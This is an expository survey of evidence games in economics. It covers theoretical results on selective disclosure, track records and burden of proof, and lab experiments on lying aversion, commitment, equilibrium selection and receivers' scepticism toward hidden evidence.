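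The definition requires more than a higher overall chance of evidence. If the chances were 50% for good evidence, 40% for no evidence and 10% for bad evidence, the professor would have evidence 60% of the time, but silence would earn 54. The definition wouldn't apply because bad evidence would have become less likely relative to no evidence.

In the professor example, types with more evidence in the silent group are worth less, so making them more likely lowers the reward. The effect is harder to see in the prosecutor's case. Suppose the juror comes to think that all the types in which A identifies the defendant are twice as likely as before, relative to the other types. The group's average falls to 0.34, even though an identification by A alone is worth 0.6, more than a case without statements, because two identifications also become more common. Rappoport proves that moving probability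 towards types with more evidence never raises the value of a receiver-optimal group, because the parts of the group with the least evidence are worth at least as much as the whole.

The theorem concerns the reward for given evidence, not the average reward. If professors actually have evidence more often, more of them can also show good evidence and earn 90, and the average salary in the first change of prior remains 60. The sender would like the receiver to underestimate how much evidence the sender is likely to have. A prosecutor, for example, would prefer jurors who don't expect much forensic evidence. Rappoport cites Shelton, Kim and Barak (2009) as finding that jurors who know more about forensics are less likely to convict on the same evidence, which fits the theorem. But such jurors may also be better at spotting weak evidence, which could also explain the finding.

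### Track records with the early weeks missing

A new hedge fund often trades with its own money before it opens to outside investors. The manager can choose how far back his published record goes, but he can't leave out weeks in the middle. Jiang models the record as a sequence of good and bad weeks, and the investor's reward as her belief that the fund is good.

Suppose that good and bad funds are equally common, and that a week is good with probability 2/3 in a good fund and 1/3 in a bad one. Taken at face value, a fund's record matters only through its lead, which is the number of good weeks minus the number of bad weeks. A lead of *k* implies odds of 2ᵏ to 1 that the fund is good.

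Jiang shows that in a truth-leaning equilibrium, the reward depends on the manager's best recent lead, *M*. This is the largest lead in any stretch that ends with the latest week, and it is zero if no such stretch has more good weeks than bad ones. The investor lowers the lead by a fixed amount *n*\*, so her belief is

1/(1 + 2^−(*M* − *n*\*)).

The discount depends on how long records tend to be. In the table, the chance that the record includes another week is the same however long it already is.

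| Best recent lead | Belief at face value | Belief if records average 3 weeks | Belief if records average 9 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 37% | 26% |
| 1 | 67% | 54% | 41% |
| 2 | 80% | 70% | 59% |

The discount is about 0.8 weeks in the first case and 1.5 in the second. Longer records make it more likely that the manager has dropped some bad early weeks, so every manager earns less.

Longer records can also lead managers to show more bad news. A record of one bad week is worth 33% at face value. If records average three weeks, a manager with that record hides it, because an empty record earns 37%. Suppose instead that records average nine weeks. If every manager with a best lead of zero showed an empty record, it would earn only 26%, and a manager with one bad week would rather show that week. In equilibrium he shows it, and enough managers with worse records also show just one bad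 week that this message and the empty record both earn 26%. More generally, a manager shows his whole record if its lead is at most *n*\* below his best recent lead.

### Large data sets and the burden of proof

Gao studies senders who hold many observations and can drop any of them. A sender with up to 100 observations, each with four possible outcomes, could hold any of about 4.6 million data sets, so solving the game type by type soon becomes impractical. Gao instead treats each data set as having exactly the mix of outcomes that the true state produces on average, and shows that this gives the right rewards in the limit as data sets grow.

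In one of Gao's examples, a developer wants to prove that a prediction algorithm is good. We can suppose that the algorithm forecasts rain. A good algorithm correctly predicts a dry day in 60% of cases and a bad one in 40%, so the bad one gives more false alarms.

| Outcome | Good algorithm | Bad algorithm | 900 cases from the bad algorithm | What its developer shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly predicts dry weather | 60% | 40% | 360 | 360 |
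| Correctly predicts rain | 20% | 20% | 180 | 120 |
| Predicts rain on a dry day | 10% | 30% | 270 | 60 |
| Misses rain | 10% | 10% | 90 | 60 |

The developer of the bad algorithm can pass off 900 cases as 600 cases from a good one. He drops most of the false alarms and some correct predictions of rain so that the mix looks right. He runs out of correct predictions of dry weather first, so he needs 60/40 = 1.5 times as much data as an honest developer. Gao shows that when comparing two states, the highest such ratio across outcomes is the only feature of the outcomes that matters. Recording the other outcomes in more detail helps the receiver only if it raises the highest ratio for some pair of states.

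The receiver doesn't know how much data the developer started with. Suppose the amount can be anything up to 1,000 cases, with amounts near 500 the most likely and the probability falling steadily to zero on either side. If good and bad algorithms are equally common, she can work out how likely it is that each message comes from a developer with a good algorithm.

| Cases shown, with the mix of a good algorithm | Receiver's belief that the algorithm is good |
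|---|---|
| 300 | 31% |
| 400 | 40% |
| 500 | 57% |
| 600 | 73% |
| 667 or more | 100% |

Gao defines the burden of proof as the amount of data needed for a given reward. To reach a reward of 57%, a developer needs 500 cases if his algorithm is good and 750 if it is bad. Good developers with little data therefore lose from selective disclosure, while bad developers with a lot of data gain.

Sometimes it isn't an equilibrium for everyone to show as much as they can. Suppose most developers have around 250 or 750 cases, and almost none have around 500. If everyone showed as much as they could, 500 cases would almost certainly come from a bad developer with 750, while 333 cases would almost certainly come from a good one. Developers with 500 cases to show would then show 333 instead. In equilibrium, some developers show less than they could, so that a range of amounts earns the same reward.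 This works like the mixing in the example with types worth 0, 2 and 3.

With more than two states, how much data a sender has can affect whether he is honest. Gao shows that in an intermediate state, a sender with a lot of data may imitate a better state, while one with a moderate amount may tell the truth and be believed. A sender with little data tells the truth but gets a lower payoff than his state warrants, because the receiver suspects him.

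### Predictions that could be tested

The theory predicts that senders hide evidence only to pass for someone worth more, and that this sometimes means showing bad news or hiding good news. The prosecutor hides an identification, the fund manager admits some bad weeks, and the developer drops some correct forecasts. Testing this prediction requires knowing what evidence the sender started with. In Gao's model, every data set that senders show has the same mix as a complete one, so no one could tell from the published data alone that anything was missing.

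The selected outcome also predicts which types earn the same reward. If a record is one that managers actually use, an investor should ignore early bad weeks in it as long as the best recent lead stays the same, whereas a naive investor would value the fund less for each one.

How rewards change with the receiver's expectations can help tell equilibria apart. Rappoport gives an example with types worth 0, 10 and −5, where each has more evidence than the one before and can imitate all the earlier ones. The last two types are equally likely. In the receiver-optimal equilibrium, they each earn 2.5 and the first type earns 0. In another equilibrium, every type shows nothing and earns the same reward. If the probability of each of the last two types rises from 25% to 40%, this shared reward rises from 1.25 to 2, while the rewards in the receiver-optimal equilibrium don't change. Rewards that rise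 when the receiver expects more evidence would therefore count against the selected outcome being the one played.

The size of the response depends on what kind of change the receiver expects. Gao states too broadly that all senders earn less if larger amounts of data become more likely in the sense of first-order stochastic dominance, meaning that the chance of exceeding any given amount rises or stays the same. In the forecasting example, suppose a few of the developers with about 750 cases have about 900 instead. The average amount of data rises, but fewer bad developers can show exactly 500 cases, so that message becomes more convincing. Rappoport's stricter condition rules out this change because 750 cases become less likely relative to 500. A test should therefore vary the relative chances of different amounts, not just the average.

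Gao proves that as uncertainty about the amount of data disappears, every sender's reward approaches his true value, whatever the average amount.

Gieczewski and Titova prove that coalition-proofness generically selects the same groups and payoffs, so none of these tests of rewards would show that people favour the whole truth for its own sake.

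## Experiments on commitment and equilibrium choice

Truth-leaning equilibrium assumes that senders prefer telling the truth, but so slightly that any difference in reward outweighs this preference. Laboratory experiments find a much stronger preference. That could support the theory, since it gives senders a better reason to be candid, but it could also undermine the equivalence theorem, which assumes that senders care only about the reward.

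### How much people give up to avoid lying

*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combines data from 90 studies with about 44,000 participants in 47 countries. In a typical experiment, each participant rolls a die in private, reports the result, and earns more for reporting a higher number. Nobody can tell whether a particular person lied, but the researchers know what the average report would be if everyone were honest.

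On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. If the highest report paid $1, they earned about 62 cents, compared with about 50 cents for honest reports. The share they gave up hardly changed when experimenters raised the stakes 500-fold or asked people to report up to 50 times.

Abeler and colleagues then ran new experiments with more than 1,600 people to find out why. Participants exaggerated less when the experimenter could see the true outcome. They lied more when a high outcome was common and a high report therefore looked less suspicious. When the chance of the better of two outcomes rose from 10% to 60%, the share of people who lied upwards rose by almost 30 percentage points. The researchers conclude that people want both to be honest and to look honest.

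Only the wish to be honest, as opposed to the wish to look honest, helps the argument for truth-leaning. The good professor and the mixed professor look equally honest to a dean who sees only an acceptance letter, so the wish to look honest gives neither of them a stronger reason to show the letter. The wish to be honest gives the good professor a stronger reason, because only the mixed professor is holding something back.

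These experiments also differ from evidence games in that they study lying and have no receiver who tries to work out what a report means. A professor who keeps quiet about a rejection letter says nothing false, and people may mind this less than lying. Burdea and colleagues note that people lie about 20% of the time in typical experiments without a receiver, but close to 80% of the time in some experiments with one.

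### A direct test of the equivalence

Osun and Ozbay (2025), in *Evidence Games: Lying Aversion and Commitment*, tested the theorem by having participants play a simple evidence game with and without commitment. In theory, commitment should make no difference, and receivers should give some low-value and high-value senders the same reward, as the dean does when she pays 50 for silence.

In the experiment, commitment increased the senders' overall reward and helped receivers judge the senders more accurately, according to a summary by Bates White, an economic research firm.

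Osun and Ozbay show that lying aversion can explain their results. Some senders may reveal bad evidence even though hiding it would earn them more. A receiver who can commit can exploit this when she sets the rewards.

Participants may simply have found commitment confusing, but another experiment suggests that people can respond to it sensibly. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2021), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, studied games in which the sender, rather than the receiver, can commit. In theory, commitment should make senders reveal more when their messages are unverifiable and less when they are verifiable. Participants generally responded in these directions, although not all of them behaved as the theory predicts.

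### How a cost of hiding makes promises useful

The first professor example can illustrate the mechanism, although it is not Osun and Ozbay's own model. In the example, half of professors have no evidence and are worth 60, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30. Suppose hiding a rejection letter bothers a professor as much as losing 9 in salary.

Without commitment, a professor who feels bad about hiding the letter still hides it. He gets at least 50 by staying silent, which is worth at least 41 to him after subtracting his guilt, and only 30 by showing the letter. The dean's expected squared error is therefore still 150.

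With commitment, the dean can pay *x* for silence and *x* − 9 for a rejection letter. The professor with the letter is then indifferent, and we can assume that he shows it. The dean chooses *x* to minimise

0.5(60 − *x*)² + 0.25(30 − (*x* − 9))².

The best choice is *x* = 53, so she pays 53 for silence and 44 for a rejection letter. Her expected squared error falls to 0.5 × 7² + 0.25 × 14² = 73.5.

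This promise has to be binding, because once she saw the rejection letter she would rather pay 30 than 44, and a professor who expected that would hide the letter. Such a promise would not help her in an ordinary evidence game, but it does here because the professor accepts 9 less in return for a clear conscience.

The table shows what happens with other costs.

| Cost of hiding | Promised salary for silence | Promised salary for a rejection letter | Squared error without commitment | Squared error with commitment |
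|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 150 | 150 |
| 1 | 50.3 | 49.3 | 150 | 140 |
| 9 | 53 | 44 | 150 | 73.5 |
| 20 | 56.7 | 36.7 | 150 | 17 |
| 30 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 0 |

As the professors' cost of hiding evidence shrinks to zero, so does the value of commitment, which is consistent with the theorem. But even a cost of 1 reduces the squared error by about 10. Without commitment, the cost has no effect on salaries until it exceeds 20, so the dean might never notice it.

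When the cost is 9, commitment makes both affected types better off. The professor with no evidence earns 3 more. The professor with bad evidence earns 6 less but avoids a cost of 9.

The average salary, however, stays at 60. With quadratic loss, this is true whatever the cost of hiding, because adding the same amount to every salary doesn't change what anyone shows, so the dean does best to make the average salary equal the average value. The example therefore doesn't explain why commitment increased the senders' overall reward in Osun and Ozbay's experiment. One possible reason is that, without commitment, receivers paid senders less on average than they were worth.

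The value of commitment also depends on what kind of honesty people have. Suppose that 40% of professors with bad evidence always show it, however much salary they lose, and the rest don't mind hiding it at all. Silence then earns about 53, a rejection letter earns 30, and the expected squared error is about 104. Commitment can't improve on this, because the honest professors show the letter without a reward and the others would show it only if it earned as much as silence. Commitment helps only if some professors would hide the letter when it earns 30 but show it for a higher salary that is still below the one for silence.

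The meta-study gives some reason to doubt that many people are like this, since changing the stakes had so little effect on how much people lied. But Osun and Ozbay's result suggests that enough people are, and it is more direct evidence because it comes from an evidence game.

### Which equilibrium people play

Burdea and colleagues studied games with many equilibria, based on Glazer and Rubinstein's models of persuasion. They recruited 540 people, who each played 30 rounds as either a sender or a receiver. In each round, the sender gets two cards numbered from 1 to 9 and tells the receiver what they are, truthfully or not. In one version, a hand is good if the cards add up to at least 11. The sender earns a point if the receiver accepts the hand, and the receiver earns a point if she accepts a good hand or rejects a bad one.

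The experiment had three treatments. In one, the receiver sees neither card. In another, the sender chooses one card to show the receiver. In the third, the receiver chooses one card to check.

In the receiver's best equilibrium of both games with evidence, she accepts a hand if it contains a 7 or higher, and she is right 81% of the time. But when the sender chooses the card, the game also has the equilibrium mentioned earlier, in which evidence is useless. Senders with good hands show their lower card, senders with bad hands show their higher card, and the receiver rejects everyone. She is right only 56% of the time, and no sender can gain by showing a different card.

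Coalition-proofness rules out this equilibrium, but truth-leaning can't, because no sender can show both cards. Senders who have a 7 or higher could announce that they will all show their highest card. Even a 7 would then come from a good hand 7 times out of 13, so the receiver would accept it. However, coalition-proofness does not single out the receiver's best equilibrium, because the senders' best equilibrium also survives. In that equilibrium, the receiver accepts any hand with a 6 or higher and is right about 75% of the time.

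The table gives the receivers' average points per round. The last column shows what they could have earned by responding as well as possible to the senders they actually faced.

| Good hand | Evidence | Observed | With no information | Receiver's best equilibrium | Best response to actual senders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 11 | None | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| At least 11 | Receiver checks a card | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
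| At least 11 | Sender shows a card | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| At least 9 | None | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| At least 9 | Receiver checks a card | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| At least 9 | Sender shows a card | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

Evidence helped receivers a great deal, and their payoffs did not differ significantly with who chose the card. They came fairly close to their best equilibrium payoff in both games, though they fell significantly short of it when the sender chose.

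In the version with a threshold of 11, senders who chose the card almost always showed the higher one. Receivers accepted 82% of hands with a 7 or higher and 16% of the others. The receiver's best equilibrium predicted 83% of receivers' decisions, compared with 75% when receivers chose the card. Senders earned 0.52 points on average, much closer to the 0.56 they would get in the receiver's best equilibrium than to the 0.69 they would get in their own best equilibrium.

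Honesty doesn't seem to be the main reason for this. Across the six treatments, senders with bad hands told the truth about both cards only 12% to 23% of the time. A simpler explanation is that people find it natural to show their strongest evidence and to accept a claim if the evidence is strong enough. This supports the earlier objection that leaving out bad news can also be a focal point.

The experiment also gives some evidence about whether senders tell the truth when lying gains them little. When senders chose the card and the threshold was 11, those with a bad hand and no card above 6 had little chance of success whatever they said. They told the truth 25% of the time, compared with 7% for those with a bad hand who could show a 7 or higher. The difference is in the direction truth-leaning would suggest, but senders with little to gain still lied three-quarters of the time.

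They may have had a reason, since receivers accepted about 14% of their hands. Jiang's argument for purifiable truthful equilibria relies on this kind of doubt. When receivers chose the card, senders with bad hands were about equally honest whether or not they had a high card.

Burdea and colleagues also asked how well a receiver would do against these senders if she followed one of the best committed rules. One such rule, accepting if the sender claims to have a good hand and shows a 7 or higher, would have earned her 99.4% of the most she could get. A receiver who announced this rule would therefore have almost no reason to break it later, provided senders kept behaving the same way. We can't tell from the experiment whether they would, because no receiver in it could commit.

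### When a misreport becomes a lie

In *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms*, Brown, Park and Velez (2026) tested whether the wording of a choice affects which equilibrium people play. In their experiment, two workers are each equally likely to be a beginner or an expert, and each reports being one or the other. The reports determine their tasks and salaries. A third participant, the staffer, makes no decisions but earns more when the reports are accurate.

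A beginner earns the same whichever report he makes, but if he claims to be an expert, the other worker gains $2 and the staffer loses $2. There are therefore two equilibria of interest, one in which everyone tells the truth and one in which everyone claims to be an expert. The workers do better in the second.

Better rules can't solve this problem. Brown and colleagues credit Rafael Repullo with proving in 1985 that if the desired equilibrium has to work whatever the workers believe about each other, any scheme that has it also has the undesired one. Beginners can do whatever experts do under the new scheme.

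The researchers instead changed the labels. Some workers chose between "Option A" and "Option B", while others had to type "I am a beginner" or "I am an expert". The payoffs were the same for both groups. Beginners chose the truthful option 20% of the time with neutral labels and 65% of the time when the alternative was an explicit lie. The workers' preferred equilibrium became about 39 percentage points less common. The staffer's average payoff rose by $0.90 from $3.27, and the two workers together lost about $1.01.

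Brown and colleagues also changed the incentives by letting workers leave the question blank. They set the payoffs so that a beginner who claimed to be an expert would lose money if the other worker left it blank. With neutral labels, this made the workers' preferred equilibrium only 11 percentage points less common, a difference that could be due to chance. Workers left the question blank less than 5% of the time, so the expected loss was only a few cents. Explicit labels and the blank option together made that equilibrium 38 points less common.

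This is an unusually direct test of whether people tell the truth when lying gains them nothing. When the lie was explicit, most beginners told the truth, but about a third lied. Truth-leaning assumes that people always tell the truth in a tie, but a preference for honesty competes with other motives, such as the wish to help a colleague.

The results also suggest that people told the truth because they disliked lying, rather than because truth was a focal point. A beginner's pay didn't depend on his report, so he had no financial reason to match what the other worker expected. He might still have wanted to return a favour he expected from the other worker.

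Hiding a rejection letter falls between the two versions of the experiment. It involves no false statement, but the professor knows he is leaving a false impression. If wording matters as much in evidence games, the dean could do better by asking the professor whether he has received any other decisions. In the standard model, his answer would be cheap talk and would change nothing. In practice, he would have to lie to keep the letter secret, so some professors who would have kept quiet might disclose it.

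### How much honesty the theory needs

A small share of honest professors is enough to select the informative equilibrium. In the example with four types of professor, suppose 11% of each type always show everything they have and the rest care only about money.

If the other good professors stayed silent, silence would earn at most 60.9, while the acceptance letter would earn at least 61.8, even if every other mixed professor showed it alone. The good professors would therefore all show their letters, and the uninformative equilibrium would no longer exist. This doesn't depend on how the dean interprets unexpected messages, because honest professors already send every message that matters. In the new equilibrium, the acceptance letter earns about 91 and silence about 51, close to truth-leaning's prediction of 90 and 50.

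Honesty at this level seems plausible. Although most senders lied in Burdea and colleagues' experiment, at least 12% of those with bad hands admitted it in every treatment. Those senders were making statements about cards rather than decisions about evidence, but Osun and Ozbay's results suggest that some people also reveal bad evidence against their own interest.

The claim that commitment adds nothing is less robust, because it fails if some people would accept a moderately lower reward to avoid hiding anything. So a real preference for telling the truth makes the selected equilibrium more plausible, but also gives the receiver a reason to want commitment.

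None of this shows that people would reach the informative equilibrium from the uninformative one. An experiment could test this by having participants play the game with four types of professor after several rounds in which nobody could show any evidence. If receivers then kept paying about 60 whatever they were shown, that would suggest the uninformative equilibrium can persist in practice. If salaries moved towards 90 and 50, both truth-leaning and coalition-proofness would have predicted the outcome correctly. Asking receivers what they believed when they first saw an acceptance letter alone could help to explain the change. Under truth-leaning, they should take the letter at face value and pay 102, while a joint deviation by the good and mixed professors would make it worth 90.

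## Experiments on selective disclosure and scepticism

In the informative equilibrium, the dean pays a silent professor 50 because she infers how many silent professors are hiding a rejection letter. Several laboratory experiments have studied how well people make this kind of inference and what senders show when they have more evidence than they can present.

### How people read silence

*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) tested unravelling in its simplest form with 324 people who each played 45 rounds. The sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and either reports it truthfully or says nothing. The receiver then guesses the number. She earns more the closer her guess is, and the sender earns more the higher it is. In equilibrium, senders report every number above 1, so receivers should treat silence as a 1.

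| | No feedback, fixed roles | No feedback, changing roles | Feedback, changing roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senders who reported a 1 | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| Senders who reported a 2 | 42% | 43% | 50% |
| Senders who reported a 3 | 82% | 78% | 85% |
| Average hidden number | 1.73 | 1.80 | 1.68 |
| Average guess after silence | 2.24 | 2.28 | 1.90 |
| Average hidden number, last 15 rounds | 1.59 | 1.67 | 1.46 |
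| Average guess after silence, last 15 rounds | 2.18 | 2.09 | 1.50 |

Without feedback, most senders with a 2 hid it. This was the better choice, because receivers' average guess after silence was above 2. Receivers guessed about half a point too high, which is the error we would see if 40% of them inferred nothing from silence and guessed the overall average of 3, while the rest guessed correctly.

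The participants' stated beliefs suggest that the error comes from receivers misjudging which numbers senders hide. Senders in the sessions without feedback predicted the average guess after silence quite accurately. Receivers knew that hardly anyone reports a 1, but thought senders reported only about 27% of 2s, when the true figure was over 40%. They therefore overestimated the chance that a hidden number was a 2 or a 3.

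This mistake was hard to remove. People who had played both roles made it as often as people who had only been receivers. Raising the stakes tenfold didn't help, and neither did showing people how often senders had reported each number. Telling them the true number after every round did help, and by the last 15 rounds their guesses were almost exactly right. In the published version, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) therefore write that many receivers are not sceptical enough "in the absence of repeated feedback".

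The theory of evidence games assumes that receivers read silence correctly, so it describes experienced receivers better than inexperienced ones. Inexperienced receivers change the size of the rewards, but they do not necessarily support the uninformative equilibrium. Suppose a share *n* of deans are naive and pay 102 for an acceptance letter alone and 60 for silence. If nobody shows any evidence, the other deans also pay 60 for silence, and they might pay as little as 42 for an unexpected acceptance letter. The letter then earns at least 42 + 60*n* on average, which is more than 60 once *n* is above 30%, so the good and mixed professors would both show it.

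Even a smaller share of naive deans makes the uninformative equilibrium harder to sustain. If 20% are naive, the other deans can pay at most 49.5 for the letter, so they must be at least 87.5% sure that it comes from the mixed professor.

### Scepticism that senders expect and receivers lack

Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, tested whether receivers become more suspicious when they see a sender disclose one thing and withhold another. The subjects were 120 students, who got no feedback. Half of them played a game much like the one above. The other half played a game in which the sender had two independent numbers and could report both, either one or neither, and the receiver guessed each number.

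Senders with two numbers disclosed more of their bad news, reporting 33% of their 1s and 2s, compared with 17% for senders with one number. They still reported only one of their numbers in more than a third of rounds, and the number they hid was almost never higher than the one they reported.

Senders disclosed more because they expected scepticism that receivers didn't show. They expected receivers to guess 1.97 on average for a hidden number if they reported neither, but only 1.75 if they reported the other one. Receivers in fact guessed about 2.6 in both cases, compared with 2.25 in the game with one number. The true average of the hidden numbers was below 2 in every case. Receivers' stated beliefs about a hidden number were no more pessimistic when the sender had disclosed the other one. They seem to have treated the sender's two decisions as unrelated.

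Senders could therefore have earned more by hiding more. A researcher who looked only at the senders' disclosures might conclude that receivers had become more sceptical, when only the senders' expectations had changed.

Because guesses in the experiment had to be whole numbers, the game with two numbers has a second equilibrium besides full disclosure. In it, senders stay silent if they have two 1s, two 2s, a 1 and a 2, or a 1 and a 3, and receivers respond to silence by guessing 2 for both numbers. Truth-leaning rules this out, because a sender with two 2s gets the same guesses whether or not he reports them, and so would report them. The best guess after silence would then fall to 1. Participants' behaviour fitted neither equilibrium well, so we can't tell from it whether truth-leaning influenced them.

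### Choosing which evidence to show

*The Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Farina, Fréchette and colleagues, 2026) reports the most detailed experiment on selection. An urn is equally likely to be red or yellow and contains balls marked A, B, C and D. In the red urn, 45% of the balls are As, 25% Bs, 20% Cs and 10% Ds. The yellow urn has these proportions in reverse. The sender sees the urn's colour and *N* balls drawn from it, and can show the receiver up to *K* of them. The receiver then states how likely the urn is to be red. She earns more if her answer is accurate, and the sender earns more if it is high.

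The experiment had six treatments, with *K* equal to 1 or 3 and *N* equal to *K*, 10 or 50. Each of the 414 students played 30 rounds, with full feedback after every round. The analysis uses the last 15 rounds.

When *K* is smaller than *N*, no message can reveal the whole truth, so truth-leaning can't select among the several equilibria. In one equilibrium, nobody shows any balls, because receivers would take any ball as a sign that the urn is yellow. No ball could disprove this, since both urns contain every letter.

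Farina and colleagues instead test what they call the maximally selective equilibrium, in which senders show their *K* best balls whatever the colour of the urn. Showing or hiding a D makes no difference. They prove that this is the only possible outcome if receivers always respond more favourably to better balls. In the experiment, the better of two messages received the more favourable average response in 90% of comparisons.

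Coalition-proofness also applies to this game. Senders with an A could all announce that they will show one, and they would earn more than the 50% they get when everyone is silent. When *K* is 1, Gieczewski and Titova's greedy procedure leads to the maximally selective outcome. Senders with an A form the first group, those whose best ball is a B form the next, and so on.

The theory predicts that receivers will discount the same message more heavily as *N* grows, because senders can be choosier. Messages may become more informative at first, but should become uninformative if *N* grows large enough. With 10 balls, a message of three As is strong evidence of a red urn, because a sender with a red urn has at least three As 90% of the time and one with a yellow urn only 7% of the time. With 50 balls, the same message is weak evidence, because even a sender with a yellow urn has at least three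 As 89% of the time.

Informativeness in the table is the correlation between the urn's colour and the receiver's answer. The column for senders' messages shows what this correlation would have been if receivers had responded as well as possible to what senders did.

| *K* | *N* | Equilibrium prediction | Senders' messages | Receivers' actual answers | Average overestimate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
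| 1 | 1 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 11.7 |
| 1 | 50 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 5.2 |
| 3 | 10 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 50 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 12.1 |

Senders' messages changed with *K* and *N* in the predicted directions, though not every change was statistically significant. Across the treatments, 56% of senders followed the maximally selective strategy in at least 80% of rounds. When *K* equalled *N*, senders showed only about two-thirds of the balls they could, which is less than any version of the equilibrium allows. When they had more balls than they could show, they almost always showed as many as allowed, so they hid evidence by choosing which balls to show rather than by showing fewer.

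### Senders who avoid deceiving

The largest departure from the theory is that messages stayed informative when *N* was 50. Farina and colleagues trace this to a minority of senders whom they call deception-averse. These senders show their best balls when the urn is red, as everyone else does, but when it is yellow they avoid showing good balls and often show their worst ones. They made up 18% of senders when *K* and *N* were both 1. When *K* was 3, they made up 9% with *N* at 10 and 17% with *N* at 50.

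Deception aversion is distinct from lying aversion here because nobody in this game can lie. An A from a yellow urn is a genuine A, but showing it would mislead the receiver. The game is closer to the professor's situation than the die-rolling experiments are.

It is also far stronger than the vanishing bonus in truth-leaning. When *K* was 3, deception-averse senders earned about 34 cents less per round than the equilibrium-like majority with 10 balls, and about 17 cents less with 50. The shares of deception-averse senders lie on either side of 11%, the share of honest professors that was enough to break the uninformative equilibrium in the earlier example. A deception-averse professor would show his acceptance letter if he were good but wouldn't show it alone if he were mixed, which is the difference truth-leaning requires.

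Deception-averse senders don't always show the whole truth when they can. Suppose a sender draws one ball, an A, from a yellow urn and is allowed to show it. He would show it if he received a bonus for showing all his evidence, but if he is deception-averse, he hides it because seeing it would lead the receiver to the wrong conclusion.

This makes compulsory disclosure less useful than one might expect. Making senders show every ball would stop them from hiding bad ones, but it would also stop deception-averse senders from hiding misleadingly good ones. Farina and colleagues estimate that messages would become slightly less informative overall. In their simulation of the treatment with one ball, the informativeness of receivers' answers stays at 0.32 if receivers respond as before, and rises only to 0.34 if they respond correctly on average to evidence they know is complete.

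### Receivers who don't discount enough

Receivers were too optimistic in every treatment, but they understood that senders were selecting what to disclose. At face value, a single A implies a 45/(45 + 10) = 82% chance that the urn is red, which is what receivers answered on average when *N* was 1. When *N* was 50, they answered 64%. If senders had followed the equilibrium, the right answer would have been barely above 50%, since almost every sender with 50 balls has an A.

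For messages of the same quality, receivers lowered their answers by two-thirds to four-fifths as much as senders' actual behaviour warranted. Their errors were similar in size for hidden evidence and selected evidence. After silence, they overestimated the chance of red by about 10 points when *K* and *N* were both 1, and by 15 when both were 3. After a full set of selected balls, they overestimated it by between 5 and 12 points.

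Farina and colleagues show that they can account for this pattern by assuming that some receivers are naive and the rest behave as the theory predicts. Naive receivers take the evidence they see at face value and infer nothing from what is missing.

### When senders don't all want to look better

In *Communication with Evidence in the Lab*, Hagenbach and Perez-Richet (2018) varied what senders want. The sender gets two cards, which are both yellow, both blue or one of each, with equal probability. He can show both cards, one or neither. The receiver earns 3 points if she identifies the hand and nothing otherwise. The sender earns 3 points or nothing, depending on his hand and her answer. The 354 participants learned the result of every round.

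We can picture the sender's incentives by drawing an arrow from each hand to every hand the sender would rather be thought to hold. In an evidence game, arrows point only to hands of higher value, so they never form a cycle. Some of the experiment's games did have cycles. For example, a sender with two yellow cards might want to pass for one with two blue cards, and vice versa.

Games without cycles always have an equilibrium in which the receiver learns the hand. She does this by reading every vague message sceptically, attributing it to a hand that no other possible sender would want to imitate. Some games with cycles also have such an equilibrium. The table covers only games with this kind of equilibrium.

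| Game | Receivers who identified the hand | Receivers who read silence sceptically |
|---|---|---|
| No cycle, one hand has something to hide | 96% | 98% |
| No cycle, two hands have something to hide | 73% | 68% |
| Cycle | 72% | 8% |

The last row is the most useful for judging selection criteria. In that game, senders with two yellow cards and senders with two blue cards want to pass for each other, while a sender with one of each wants to be identified. Full revelation requires the receiver to attribute silence to a sender with the mixed hand, who has no reason to be silent. Participants didn't do this. In one session, receivers put 0.2% probability on the mixed hand after silence and split the rest evenly between the other two hands. They were nearly right, since only senders with those two hands had stayed silent.

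People didn't sustain an equilibrium that needed an implausible belief, even though receivers would have done best in it. Senders with either of the two matched hands ended up hiding them, much as they could have made a joint announcement under Farrell's criterion for cheap talk. Gieczewski and Titova's version of that criterion doesn't cover this game because senders want different responses depending on which of the two hands they hold.

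Hagenbach and Perez-Richet find that a model of step-by-step reasoning fits better than full revelation. It relies on obvious dominance, which Li introduced in 2017. One strategy obviously dominates another if its worst possible result is at least as good as the other's best, counting from the point where they first differ. Players repeatedly discard dominated strategies, without working out any probabilities:

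1. Receivers rule out any hand that the cards they see contradict.
2. Senders who want to be identified show both cards. The others send a vague message that might help them.
3. Receivers stop attributing vague messages to senders who would have shown both cards or could not have gained from being vague.
4. Senders drop vague messages that would now give them away.

About 97% of receivers' choices and 86% of senders' choices were consistent with every step. These figures overstate the model's success, because it often allows several choices and many situations give a player no chance to violate it. When the last step did rule out a choice, senders violated it a third of the time. Still, people reasoned well about who would want to send a message. Tests for off-path beliefs based on who would gain from deviating rely on similar reasoning, but they also require players to know which equilibrium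 they are departing from.

### Do people tell the truth when it makes no difference?

Brown and colleagues' experiment with beginners and experts directly tested truth-leaning's assumption that people are honest when honesty and dishonesty would give them the same payoff. The experiments on hard evidence test it only indirectly, because participants rarely faced such ties. The theories behind these experiments predict ties, but receivers were unsure or too generous.

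In Jin and colleagues' game, a sender with a 1 is indifferent in equilibrium between reporting it and staying silent. In practice, silence earned more. The two came closest in the last five of the 45 rounds with feedback, when the average guess after silence had fallen to 1.43. The average guess after a reported 1 was about 1.3 over those sessions, perhaps because receivers felt sorry for senders who admitted to it. Even so, senders with a 1 reported it only 2 times out of 46.

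Hagenbach and Perez-Richet's senders behaved in much the same way. In games without cycles, senders with something to hide showed both cards only 5% of the time, even though receivers in the simplest of these games correctly inferred what silence meant almost every time. These senders were certain to earn nothing if they showed both cards, but had a small chance of earning 3 points if they hid them.

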